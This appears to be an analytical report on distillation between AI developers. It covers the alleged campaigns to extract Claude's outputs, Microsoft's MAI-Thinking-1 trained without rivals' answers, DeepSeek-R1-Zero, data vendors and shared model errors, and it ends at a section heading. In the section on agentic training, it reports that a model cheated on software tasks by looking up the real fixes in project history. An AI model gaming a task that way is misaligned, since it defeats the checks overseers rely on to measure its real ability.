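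Filtering a teacher's answers doesn't always improve the student. Guha and colleagues tried many ways of removing bad answers, and none worked significantly better than keeping them all. A wrong answer can contain mostly sound reasoning, and discarding it leaves the student with less to learn from. Guha's team nevertheless reports a student that outperformed its teacher in legal reasoning. Busbridge and colleagues also found students with lower losses than their teachers, although their own scaling law doesn't allow for this because its imitation term is always positive.

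A student can also surpass its teachers by learning from several of them. If it learns mathematics from one specialist and code from another, it can be better overall than either, even if it is slightly worse than each in that specialist's own subject. Later RL removes the limit set by the teachers, because the student then learns from test results instead of from their answers. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a further step between SFT and RL, in which the model was trained on pairs of better and worse answers. This improved its reasoning beyond what SFT alone had achieved. In principle, such a pair can be useful even when the student could have written the better answer itself, because training uses the difference between the two.

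These cases show that a student can surpass its teacher, but in none of them did a follower overtake a rival's frontier model in general capability. In the DeepSeek case, the teacher and student were versions of the same model, and the legal student surpassed its teacher in only one field. To take the lead, a follower would also have to surpass its teacher by more than the leader improves in the meantime.

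### How much compute distillation saves

Epoch AI's estimate that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold rests on three comparisons. The first estimates how much pretraining compute Qwen2.5 models would need, without distillation, to match the scores of models distilled from R1. The saving was several-fold on GPQA but well over a hundredfold on MATH. Epoch AI finds this difference suspicious and rightly treats the larger figure as a sign of how misleading a single benchmark can be.

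The second comparison is with Olmo 3, which used distillation and trained on about a sixth as many tokens as Alibaba's Qwen 3. Epoch AI treats this sixfold difference as an upper bound on the saving from distillation, and says Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size. Ettinger and colleagues, who developed Olmo 3, claim only that they narrowed the gap. Olmo 3.1 Think, the best version, beats Qwen 3 32B by 78 to 71 on AIME 2025, but trails it by 58 to 67 on GPQA and 83 to 90 on LiveCodeBench.

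Epoch AI's third comparison uses OpenAI's smaller models, which Epoch thinks may have several times fewer weights than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but the small models do worse when a task needs a lot of knowledge. Having fewer weights is different from needing less training compute, so these comparisons don't measure quite the same thing.

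Distillation may save a developer much of the compute used in post-training. Fine-tuning the 32-billion-weight student on R1's data took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, by the common rule of thumb that training takes 6 FLOP per weight per token. Everything DeepSeek added to V3 to make R1 took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP on Epoch AI's figures, roughly 300 times as much. The student ended up somewhat weaker than R1.

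Yet post-training made up only 15% of R1's total compute. A follower that built a model of the same size and skipped post-training entirely would still need 85% of the compute, a saving of less than 1.2-fold. To save several-fold in the final training run, the follower would have to get the same performance from a base model that was smaller or had less pretraining, and judging by R1's students, that model would probably lose knowledge. The possible saving grows as leaders put more of their compute into RL. If RL took half of the total, skipping it would save at most twofold, and the actual saving would be smaller because a follower would still have to do some RL itself.

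Much of the benefit of distillation probably comes outside the final training run. Olmo 3's final training took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, or 1.4 million chip-hours. According to Interconnects, the team also used millions of chip-hours on a government supercomputer and cloud services to generate synthetic data. The chips weren't all the same, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but preparing the data may well have taken more computing than training the model. A developer that buys finished text from a rival's API avoids this expense.

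### What the reported campaigns could buy

The number of tokens in a campaign depends on the length of each exchange. In February, Interconnects assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which would be reasonable for long reasoning traces. But in agentic work an exchange can be a single step, such as opening a file, and the reply may be only a few hundred tokens. The table therefore includes a lower assumption of 500 tokens. Its first columns give the minimum numbers of exchanges that Anthropic reported in 2026, and the rest give total tokens, in billions.

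| Campaign | Exchanges | At 500 tokens each | At 10,000 | At 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, disclosed in February | 150,000 | 0.075 | 1.5 | 3.75 |
| MiniMax, disclosed in February | 13 million | 6.5 | 130 | 325 |
| DeepSeek, July | 12.1 million | 6 | 121 | 303 |
| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | 76 | 1,510 | 3,775 |

Training R1's students took 4.3 billion tokens. Olmo 3's SFT set had 20 billion, and Interconnects says a set ten times larger would have been very reasonable. On Interconnects' assumption, MiniMax could have filled all or most of that larger set from Claude. The tokens it collected would still have been only about 1% of a 30-trillion-token pretraining run, which is roughly five times as long as Olmo 3's. So a campaign of this size could transform a model's post-training but couldn't replace its pretraining. Alibaba's campaign would be 5% to 13% of such a run,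 enough to make a real difference in mid-training too.

The effect of DeepSeek's smaller campaign is harder to judge. In February Lambert judged that its 150,000 exchanges would have a "negligible impact" on DeepSeek's next model. But if the exchanges were as long as he assumed, they would contain 35% to 87% as many tokens as DeepSeek used to distil R1. OpenThoughts also got large improvements from just 31,600 examples.

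Both can be true, because those experiments used small students with little prior training in reasoning, so nearly everything in R1's traces was new to them. By 2026 DeepSeek had spent more than a year building reasoning models and could generate good traces itself, so another few billion tokens of the same kind would have taught its model much less. The same data could help a company starting from nothing a great deal.

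DeepSeek allegedly used some of the exchanges only to grade answers. A grade may take only a few tokens, so the total could be closer to the table's lowest figure, 75 million, which is under 2% of R1's distillation set. Lambert also thinks that text without the reasoning traces would be very hard to train on. If DeepSeek got only Claude's final answers, comparing them with R1's full traces would greatly overstate their value. Those few exchanges could still have helped DeepSeek start training a grader or a new skill, so Lambert's conclusion is plausible but doesn't follow from the volume alone.

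His judgement also doesn't apply to the July campaign. This time DeepSeek was allegedly seeking reasoning traces, so long exchanges are more likely. If only a tenth of the 12.1 million exchanges produced usable traces of 10,000 tokens each, DeepSeek would have collected 12 billion tokens in a fortnight, almost three times the data set it used to distil R1.

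## Models built without a rival's outputs

Experiments can show how much a teacher model helps, but the best evidence on whether a developer needs a rival's outputs comes from models built without them. The obvious candidates are models that set new records, because their developers had no stronger released model to copy for the final advance.

### The argument from leadership

Since 2023, every frontier model has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI. At least four developers have held the top ECI score. The table gives the main changes but omits some records, including any between November 2025 and June 2026.

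| Model | Developer | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 126 |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | 143 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | March 2025 | 144 |
| o3 | OpenAI | April 2025 | 147 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 150 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | November 2025 | 154 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | June 2026 | 162 |
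| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | later in 2026 | 166 |

On these scores, the lead changed five times in the eleven months between o1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Some of those changes may not be real. Grok 4 beat o3 by only 0.7 points, and each score has a margin of error of about two points.

GPT-4 and o1 are the strongest examples of models built without a rival's outputs. When GPT-4 came out, no rival had a comparable model to learn from. OpenAI's o1 was the first reasoning model released, so rivals had published no reasoning traces for it to learn from.

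An overall lead is weaker evidence against distillation when several companies are close together, because a developer could take the lead by distilling each rival in its best subject. The actual scores are consistent with this possibility. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, led overall while Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead on software. Nothing suggests that OpenAI distilled Claude, but GPT-6 Astra's overall lead doesn't rule it out.

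Public statements don't settle the matter either. *What Did Microsoft's MAI Model Actually Train On?* (Bouchard, 2026) mentions disputed claims that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have copied from one another, but gives no details. It also says that Meta distilled Llama 4 from its own larger Llama model. xAI used a lot of compute to train Grok 4, even if it had help from rivals. Epoch AI's speculative estimate is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than seven times its estimate for GPT-5.

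The record-holders are still good evidence that a developer can reach the frontier without a stronger teacher, but they are weak evidence about followers, because they had far more compute than most followers have and outsiders don't know what they trained on. A developer that started from behind and published its methods would be a better test.

### Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1

Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, announced in June 2026 as the company's first in-house reasoning model, comes closest to being built without a rival's outputs. "We don't distill from other labs," the company wrote in Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1*. The technical report, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), describes the training at length and argues that imitation is a faster way to acquire abilities but leaves a model less robust and harder to steer. The report treats this as a design principle and doesn't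 test it against a distilled version of the same model.

Microsoft says it used no model-written text in pretraining and no distillation from other companies' models at any stage. Bouchard points out that this is narrower than a claim of "no synthetic data", because Microsoft did use its own models' outputs later in training.

The pretraining data came to 30 trillion tokens of web pages, PDFs, books, journals and public code from GitHub. Microsoft used no ready-made open data sets and excluded Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. It began with about 1.2 trillion crawled web pages, and its first filters removed a third of them. It also ran an AI-text detector over the pages, inspected sites by hand and dropped those with a lot of AI-written text. Microsoft used language models to extract text from some messy pages, but the models could only keep or delete passages,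 not add text. Mid-training used another 3.55 trillion tokens from the same collection, with more weight on science, mathematics and code.

MAI-Thinking-1 has about a trillion weights but uses only 35 billion of them for any one token. By the usual rule of 6 FLOP per active weight per token, pretraining and mid-training took

6 × (35 × 10⁹) × (33.55 × 10¹²) ≈ 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is a third of Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4 and twice its figure for DeepSeek-V3, not counting RL. Microsoft reports that 51 hours of overhead made up a tenth of the pretraining time, which implies that pretraining took about three weeks on 8,192 Nvidia GB200 chips.

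Before training the final model, Microsoft trained two models with 23 billion active weights on about 20 trillion tokens each, just to compare two mixtures of data. By the same rule, that took 5.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost 80% as much as the final model. The mixture with extra science had done better on science in small tests, but at this scale the one with more code overtook it midway through training. A rival's outputs wouldn't have revealed this, because they don't show what the rival's model trained on.

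### Learning to reason without examples

When reinforcement learning began, the model had never trained on a reasoning trace. Microsoft prompted it to think before answering and rewarded it mainly for correct answers. The training problems included more than 5 million questions with checkable answers, from textbooks, academic papers, forums, competitions and paid suppliers, plus 160,000 programming problems with tests.

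Microsoft used GRPO with 128 attempts at each problem. To save compute, it sampled 16 attempts first and dropped the problem unless between 5% and 80% of them succeeded. A task that the model solves once in 10,000 attempts would almost never pass this filter, and a teacher's transcripts would help most on such tasks. Microsoft instead relied on having enough problems of every difficulty that the model could always solve some of them. It first capped attempts at 8,000 tokens, then raised the limit in stages to 128,000 as the model improved.

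Keeping such a long run stable was the main difficulty. If training reinforces a few successful patterns too strongly, the model stops trying anything else. If it allows too much variety, the answers degenerate. Microsoft therefore adjusted a limit on how much each update could change the probability of a token. If r is the token's new probability divided by its old one, training gives no further credit for moving r outside the range

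0.4 ≤ r ≤ 2.5 + k

Here k starts at 0 and can rise to 2.5. After each step, the system measures the model's entropy, or how varied its token choices are. It raises k by 0.25 if entropy is below a target of 0.3 and lowers k by 0.25 if entropy is above it. Raising k lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster when the model becomes too predictable.

Some runs collapsed anyway, especially early in the project. Microsoft then fine-tuned a mid-trained model on attempts saved from the failed run and resumed RL from there. It did the same whenever it had a better base model, so each new base could start with the reasoning skills an earlier one had learned. About a million traces were enough to match the earlier model, not many more than the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to distil R1. Traces from several late stages of a run worked better than traces from the final model alone, perhaps because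 they were more varied.

Microsoft AI also shows how the model's reasoning changed. The task in one competition problem is to find the sum of three values of a number k. An early version of the model guessed at values by combining numbers from the question, and got 704. A later version derived four candidates (8, 32, 200 and 512), checked each against the conditions, rejected 512 and got the correct answer, 240.

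Microsoft trained three specialist models in this way, one for science, mathematics and programming contests, one for agentic work, and one for helpfulness and safety. It then fine-tuned a single model on their answers and finished with a short round of RL. The science specialist supplied 56% of the examples but 89% of the tokens, because its traces were longer.

To train the agentic specialist, Microsoft needed software tasks that a program could grade. It started with 102 million public pull requests, which are changes that programmers have proposed to shared code. About 4.9 million had the necessary tests and a linked description of the problem, and Microsoft turned 265,617 of these into verified tasks. The model sometimes cheated by looking up the real fix in a project's history, so Microsoft deleted everything after each task's starting point. Microsoft also had plenty of mathematics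 and science problems, and including them made the training more stable and improved the agentic results, so some of the model's skill in using tools came from practice at ordinary reasoning.

### How far it was from the frontier

The table shows percentage scores for MAI-Thinking-1 and other models. Microsoft collected the scores, taking its rivals' figures from the rivals' own publications. HMMT is a mathematics contest run by Harvard and MIT students. In the two SWE-Bench tests, a model has to fix real software projects, and in Terminal-Bench it has to carry out tasks by typing commands.

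| Test | MAI-Thinking-1 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 97.0 | 93.1 | – | – | 99.8 | – |
| HMMT, February 2026 | 84.9 | – | 92.7 | 95.2 | – | – |
| GPQA Diamond | 84.2 | 82.4 | 90.5 | 90.1 | 91.3 | 92.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 87.7 | 83.3 | 89.6 | 93.5 | – | – |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 73.5 | 73.1 | 80.2 | 80.6 | 80.8 | – |
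| SWE-Bench Pro | 52.8 | – | 58.6 | 55.4 | 53.4 | 57.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 46.0 | 46.4 | 66.7 | 67.9 | 65.4 | 75.1 |

Microsoft acknowledges that its model "does not lead the field". The table also leaves out Claude Fable 5, which set the ECI record in the same month as Microsoft's announcement. According to *Microsoft strikes out on its own*, nobody had published independent tests or comparisons with more recent models.

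A comparison with DeepSeek V3.2 still gives a rough estimate of how far MAI-Thinking-1 is behind the frontier. MAI-Thinking-1 did slightly better than V3.2 on four of the five tests they share and almost equalled it on the fifth. V3.2 scored 145 on the ECI, 17 points below Claude Fable 5, which is a lag of about 15 months at the recent pace of 14 points a year. This probably overstates MAI-Thinking-1's lag a little, since it did better than V3.2 in mathematics and code and came within a point of Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro. An estimate of about a year seems reasonable.

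Microsoft's model did better with human raters, who preferred its answers to those of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic's mid-sized model, by 49% to 45%. But they found its answers better only in style and concision, not in accuracy or completeness. A pleasant style can make a model look more capable than it is, as it did with the imitation models of 2023.

Microsoft's technical report gives the model's AIME 2025 score as 97.0%, or 95.0% with half the token limit. Another Microsoft page gives 95.9%, possibly because that test used a different token limit.

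The Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek, which Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude, have far less money than Microsoft, but their models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 scored higher than Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 on every test they shared. They led by about 6 points on graduate-level science and by more than 20 on Terminal-Bench, which tests agentic skills. Those skills were a main target of the alleged distillation campaigns, so this is roughly the pattern one would expect if distillation had helped them.

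Microsoft's tests of the base models support the same conclusion. They measured how well each model predicted four collections of text that none of them should have seen. Microsoft's base model did better than the Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2 bases on all four, and slightly worse than the V4 base. Microsoft chose the tests, and one of them used its own source code. But if the results are fair, Microsoft fell behind Moonshot mostly after pretraining, in the stages where developers usually add distilled data.

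There are other explanations. This was Microsoft's first reasoning model, and Moonshot may have trained its base further before K2.6. Microsoft also did not train its model on tasks like those in Terminal-Bench, and Bouchard expects the score to jump once it does. Distillation may have saved the Chinese companies a lot of work, but the comparison can't separate that effect from their greater experience with RL.

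Bouchard tries to identify how training without other models' traces made Microsoft's work harder. He lists the extra work on stable RL, the emphasis on science and code in mid-training, and some sudden jumps in the model's error early in pretraining. The RL work is a convincing example, because Microsoft links it to starting without traces. The jumps don't support his point, because Microsoft attributed them mainly to code data and an uneven distribution of work within the network, and the model recovered from them without intervention.

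### Objections to the Microsoft case

Microsoft may not have removed all the AI-written text. Code made up 55% of the pretraining tokens, and most of it came from GitHub. Microsoft describes no AI-text filter for the GitHub data, which ran to June 2025, well after programmers had started using AI assistants. If 1% of the code tokens were AI-written, the model would have trained on 164 billion AI-written tokens, about eight times the size of Olmo 3's SFT set.

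Such text is a poor substitute for a teacher model, though, because it is scattered among human work and mostly lacks the reasoning that led to the code. It also doesn't make a developer dependent on a rival, since no company can withdraw code that is already all over the web.

Microsoft also used two of Alibaba's Qwen models to choose training data for MAI-Thinking-1, though neither model generated any of it. The smaller one helped find near-duplicates, and the larger one judged the quality of web pages about programming. Both are open-weight, so Alibaba couldn't have cut off Microsoft's access.

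Reinforcement learning relied much more heavily on language models, which built the environments for software tasks, rewrote unclear task descriptions, invented practice tasks for tool use and graded many of the answers. Microsoft's system for building software tasks had a capacity of 12 million tokens a minute and produced about 20 gradable environments a minute, or one per 600,000 tokens. At that rate, the roughly 745,000 gradable environments would have taken some 450 billion tokens, although most of these were input that the models had already processed. Even at a generous 10,000 tokens per exchange, MiniMax's campaign against Claude comes to only 130 billion tokens.

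Microsoft doesn't name most of the models it used for writing tasks and grading. If some belonged to rivals, Microsoft relied on them for the same kinds of work that Zhipu and DeepSeek allegedly used Claude for. It still wouldn't have used the rivals' worked answers, which are the target of most distillation campaigns. Microsoft also limited its dependence by taking many of the software tasks, and their tests, from real programmers' work, and by scoring general helpfulness with a version of its own model trained only on human judgements.

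Microsoft trained MAI-Thinking-1 on the outputs of its own specialist models and earlier versions, so one could call it a distilled model. But those models had learned to reason by RL, and no rival could have cut off Microsoft's access to them.

Microsoft's wealth is a more serious limit on what this case shows. Its largest RL job ran on 4,864 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which are worth more than DeepSeek's entire reported allocation of Huawei chips. Microsoft also bought data from publishers and specialist suppliers, and Interconnected found that the data-supply industry is barely developed in China. The case is good evidence that a rich follower can get to within about a year of the frontier without a rival's worked answers, but it doesn't show that a start-up could afford to do the same.

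### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek, a much smaller company, had already done the central part of this, teaching a model to reason without examples. It released that model, R1-Zero, alongside R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from the V3 base model using RL on problems with checkable answers, with no supervised fine-tuning first. The model earned rewards for getting the final answer right and for setting out its reasoning and answer in the required format, but the reasoning itself was not graded.

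Over about 10,000 training steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, compared with 79.2% for OpenAI's o1. R1-Zero's solutions grew longer during training, and it began to recheck its work and try other approaches, although its training included no examples chosen to teach this.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and often mixed English with Chinese. The model was also bad at following instructions, because its rewards came only from problems with definite answers.

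DeepSeek dealt with these faults in R1 by adding a "cold start", a round of fine-tuning on a few thousand readable solutions before RL. According to its paper, it made these largely from R1-Zero's own correct solutions, which V3 and human annotators tidied up. The table shows the model's results through the later stages. IF-Eval tests whether a model obeys instructions about the form of its answer.

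| Test | R1-Zero | V3 base after the cold start | After RL on reasoning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |

The cold start made the model much better at following instructions. But the model was initially well behind R1-Zero in mathematics and science, and RL had to make up the difference. The final R1 was clearly better than R1-Zero at programming, so the later stages did more than improve presentation. But it was only two points better on AIME and four points worse on GPQA, so RL alone had already brought the model to about its final level in mathematics and science.

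R1-Zero had no fine-tuning stage, so it is less open than R1 to the suspicion that DeepSeek trained on o1's traces. Its base model might still have picked up a rival's outputs in pretraining. DeepSeek concedes that some of the web pages it used contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but says it didn't include them on purpose. To test whether this mattered, it ran the same kind of RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model that Alibaba had released before any company offered a reasoning model. The trained model scored about 22% on AIME 2024, compared with 8% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. It scored far below R1-Zero, but its improvement can't have come from a public reasoning model's traces.

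R1-Zero also weakens the objection that only a company like Microsoft could do this. Its reinforcement learning took about 101,000 chip-hours, which would cost roughly $200,000 at $2 per chip-hour. The expensive part was the large base model, which a follower has to build whether or not it distils.

RL training takes more compute now than it did for R1-Zero. Microsoft's largest RL job would use R1-Zero's 101,000 chip-hours in less than a day, and on much faster chips. R1-Zero was also trained only on problems with answers that a program could check quickly, such as mathematics and contest programming. Agentic work needs realistic environments, and R1-Zero's training had nothing comparable to the hundreds of thousands that Microsoft built.

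## How independent the routes are

Microsoft and DeepSeek taught MAI-Thinking-1 and R1-Zero to reason without a rival's worked answers, but they still used Nvidia's chips and other people's published designs, and trained on a web that contains a lot of chatbot text. Whether such routes count as independent depends on the purpose of the question. Because this dispute is about cutting developers off, two routes can be treated as independent if blocking one leaves the other open.

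Suppose one developer starts its reasoning training from Claude's traces and another starts from solutions by paid mathematicians. If the mathematicians work out the solutions themselves, the routes are independent, because the second developer can carry on when Anthropic shuts out the first. But if they paste their problems into Claude, Anthropic could also cut off the second developer's supply by closing their accounts, even though that developer never set out to distil anything.

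A block can withhold only what has not yet been shared, because nobody can recall a published paper, weights that people have already downloaded, or text that has spread across the web. Almost every language model is a Transformer, a design that Google's researchers published in 2017, but this gives Google no power over other developers. Price also matters, since Microsoft may be able to afford a substitute that costs a hundred times as much when a start-up cannot.

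### Experts and practice environments for hire

Beren, who works at the AI company Zyphra, argues that American developers also distil, but from people. They pay firms such as Scale, Surge and Mercor to find scientists, doctors and financiers who solve tasks and write down their reasoning. Chinese developers get similar text from American models and from one another. Beren suspects they do this because it is vastly cheaper for much the same quality, and says Zyphra does it too.

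Qiezi (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* ("The AI 'data factory' behind OpenAI and Anthropic"), cites figures from The Information on the size of this business. Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70% from a year earlier, and about 91% of it came from model developers. Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to the experts.

According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), recruiters offer civil rights attorneys $400 an hour. With a markup like Mercor's, that hour would cost the developer about $600. A 10,000-token reasoning trace from OpenAI's Sol costs 30 cents, at $30 per million tokens. Even if an attorney could write ten such traces in an hour, each would cost 200 times as much.

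Leading developers pay these rates for expertise that their models lack. A follower can wait until a leader has trained that expertise into a model, then get it from the model's outputs for a few cents a page. Without those outputs, the follower would have to hire the attorney itself or do without the skill until an open-weight model had it.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all buy from Mercor, so their data is not fully separate. Meta stopped working with Mercor after a security breach in March and had not resumed by July. But Scale, Surge and Handshake sell similar services, so no single vendor can cut developers off from this route.

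Chinese developers use this route more than Interconnected's account of a missing data industry suggested. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. Mercor wants more of this business and plans to open an office in Asia next year, according to Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. For a Chinese developer, then, hiring experts is not fully independent of distilling Claude, because both currently go through American companies and Washington could restrict both.

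China's data vendors are growing quickly, though. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) ("The ferocious AI data companies") puts them six months to a year behind their American counterparts. One of them, UniPat, is less than a year old and was reportedly discussing a valuation of $2.5 billion in September, with Alibaba and Tencent among the investors. A record of user behaviour in an application sells for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan ($150–440), and a full recording of someone doing a piece of work sells for about 10,000 yuan ($1,500).

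At those prices, 10,000 behaviour records would cost $1.5–4.4 million, which a start-up can afford. Buying 800,000, the number of examples DeepSeek used to distil R1, would cost roughly $120–350 million. For comparison, MiniMax spent $141 million on all its research compute in a year. Chinese vendors could therefore plausibly replace Claude as a source of first examples for a few important skills, but not yet as a source of text in bulk.

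Some of this human data may also come from models. Huxiu has heard of vendors selling synthetic data with an expert's endorsement. Developers have started testing the data they buy, and they blacklist suppliers whose data is poor. If synthetic data passes these tests, the developer has distilled somebody's model without knowing whose, and has paid the price of human data for it.

Vendors also sell the environments in which models practise during RL. In July, Mercor bought Deeptune, a start-up that designs them. Forbes's $500 million figure includes some sales of environments to Chinese developers, but nobody has published a separate figure for those. Like Lambert and Brand, Beren thinks good environments are harder to get than first examples. Even public tests can be faulty. Huxiu notes that OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified after finding real faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it checked.

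Developers can build their own environments (Microsoft built hundreds of thousands), so they could still use this route without the vendors. They would need to do more engineering, and would probably rely heavily on language models to do it.

### Customers' data and the web

A company's records of its own customers can depend on another company's model, even though they seem the most independent kind of data. If an application runs on another company's model, its records contain that model's answers alongside the customers' requests. Moonshot would have collected this mixture if, as Anthropic alleges, it passed customers' requests to Claude. Customer records are valuable enough that, according to Huxiu, a friend at DeepSeek advised the founder of a profitable AI application to forget the product and sell the data.

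The web is the one source that all developers share. Interconnected describes Common Crawl, a huge open archive of web pages, as the data set every developer started with. Anyone who trains on recent pages also distils some chatbots' text, intentionally or not. Microsoft tried to filter this text out, but Beren doubts that the company could have removed every reasoning trace, because people have posted them across the internet.

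If Beren is right, no recent model is proof that a developer can build one without using any text from other models. This hardly matters for the test, however, because no company can block text that is already on the web.

### What shared mistakes reveal

If developers used separate data, their models should make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random.

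They then estimated what makes a pair of models agree:

agreement on errors (%) = 60.2 + 5.5a + 5.4b + 2.6ab + 2.2s

Here a and b are the two models' accuracies, measured in standard deviations above the average, and s is 1 if the same company made both models and 0 otherwise. When both are wrong, two average models from different companies agree 60% of the time. If each is one standard deviation more accurate than average, this rises to 74%. Being from the same company adds only 2 percentage points. In a larger set of 349 models, sharing a developer added 7 points and sharing a design added 8, and more accurate models again agreed more.

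Leading models also make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

One possible cause is a shared teacher, which can make very different models write almost alike. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a program trained to tell which of two models wrote a text. It was right 96.5% of the time for models based on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. After the researchers fine-tuned both base models on the same ChatGPT conversations, it was right only 59.8% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

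In another test, a program trained without any text from Grok had to assign each of Grok's answers to one of five other models, and it chose ChatGPT for 82.8% of them. xAI may have trained Grok on ChatGPT's text, either deliberately or because that text was on the web. But since the program had to choose one of the five, it may have chosen ChatGPT only because ChatGPT's style is the most typical.

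Shared pretraining data is another possible explanation, and *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) provides some evidence for it. Asked to name a tree, 105 models answered "oak" 95% of the time, whereas 31% of people in an older survey named it first. American and Chinese models were about equally conventional across 96 such prompts. Parikh also looked at open models whose developers had released versions from before and after fine-tuning. The earlier versions already ranked the popular answer first among the main candidates in 56–68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance, and fine-tuning didn't raise that share. Much of the agreement therefore arises before fine-tuning, which is when most distilled data is added.

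One shared answer did come from fine-tuning. When asked to pick any word, the 105 models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time. The largest Olmo base model never gave that answer in 199 attempts, but it was the model's most common answer after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The word appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million SFT examples, so an unusual shared answer can come from a tiny part of the data.

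Some agreement needs neither explanation. A multiple-choice question may have one wrong option that is much more tempting than the others. *ADAGE* (2026) found models converging on the same wrong answers about proverbs even in Amharic, where they did little better than guessing, and attributes this to the design of the options. If the answer key is wrong, good models would agree on the right answer and the researchers would count it as a shared error. This could partly explain why better models agree more.

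Measurements can also exaggerate how similar models are. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that different developers' models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20–32% of pairs of answers with clearly different ideas also pass the first study's similarity threshold, just because they answer the same request. The first study's pairs passed two to three times as often, so a smaller effect remains.

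Shared errors are thus poor evidence of distillation. Even methods designed to trace a model's ancestry cannot always tell distillation from other causes of similarity. *TokenPrint* (2026) could not reliably tell models distilled from DeepSeek's apart from other Chinese models, which may merely have been trained on similar data. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) found that an Nvidia model openly built on Llama looked more like Alibaba's Qwen, presumably because heavy post-training had erased the traces of Llama.

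### How methods spread

Methods spread faster than data, often without permission. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI first showed a reasoning model, and Epoch AI says several other companies also followed within months, some with several times less compute. Epoch AI has also heard secondhand that Anthropic had a working version about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI had disclosed little about the training, but competitors learned from the announcement that the idea worked, which made it worth looking for the details.

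Biology offers a better-documented case. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, won a major competition in late 2020. Within seven months, a small academic team that knew the outline of its design, but not the exact network or training methods, had built its own program, RoseTTAFold. On Epoch AI's reading of the published charts, RoseTTAFold scored 80% on an accuracy measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%, and it took about half as much compute to train. The team got close without the full details of AlphaFold 2, though a ten-point gap is not trivial.

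Researchers carry methods with them when they change jobs. Some have gone from OpenAI to the French company Mistral, and others move from universities to the leading companies. To gauge how much such borrowing helps, Epoch AI cites an economic study in which a firm's market value rose by a modest 2–3% when other firms in its field spent 10% more on research.

Open publication probably contributes more. Microsoft AI's report on MAI-Thinking-1 credits a long list of competitors:

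- The model alternates five layers that look only at nearby text with one that looks at all of it, a pattern from Google's Gemma 3.
- Many of its layers contain 512 "experts", groups of weights of which only eight work on any one token. The way it compresses data on the way to them comes from Nvidia's LatentMoE.
- Microsoft adjusted the size of those experts to suit DeepEP, DeepSeek's software for moving data between chips. Its RL method, GRPO, is also DeepSeek's.
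- To split text into tokens, the model uses OpenAI's vocabulary of 200,019 tokens. Microsoft had seen somewhat better results with its own, but OpenAI's worked with its existing tools.

So MAI-Thinking-1 is far more independent in its data than in its methods. These methods are all public, so none of the four companies could take them away, but they could stop publishing new ones. According to Mertens and colleagues' figures, shared improvements are worth about a threefold increase in compute each year. A developer cut off from them would have to make up the difference or fall steadily behind, even if it kept all its chips.

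How much a copied method helps also depends on scale. Microsoft AI warns that the benefits of an innovation often shrink as training runs get larger, so it tests each change on a series of models with between 365 million and 35.6 billion active weights. Other innovations, such as the Transformer, help more at larger scales. Such a design might cut the compute needed by a factor of three at a follower's scale and by a factor of six for a leader with ten times the compute. If both adopt it, the leader's effective advantage grows from tenfold to twentyfold.

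The best method can also depend on the chips. Microsoft compared its layout, which puts experts in every other layer, with two versions that put them in every layer. All three were about equally efficient when measured in FLOP, but on Microsoft's Nvidia chips its layout took 73–82% as long as the others to reach the same quality. A company that has to switch to Huawei's chips can still read all the papers, but it would have to redo many such comparisons.

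### Inkling and borrowing from China

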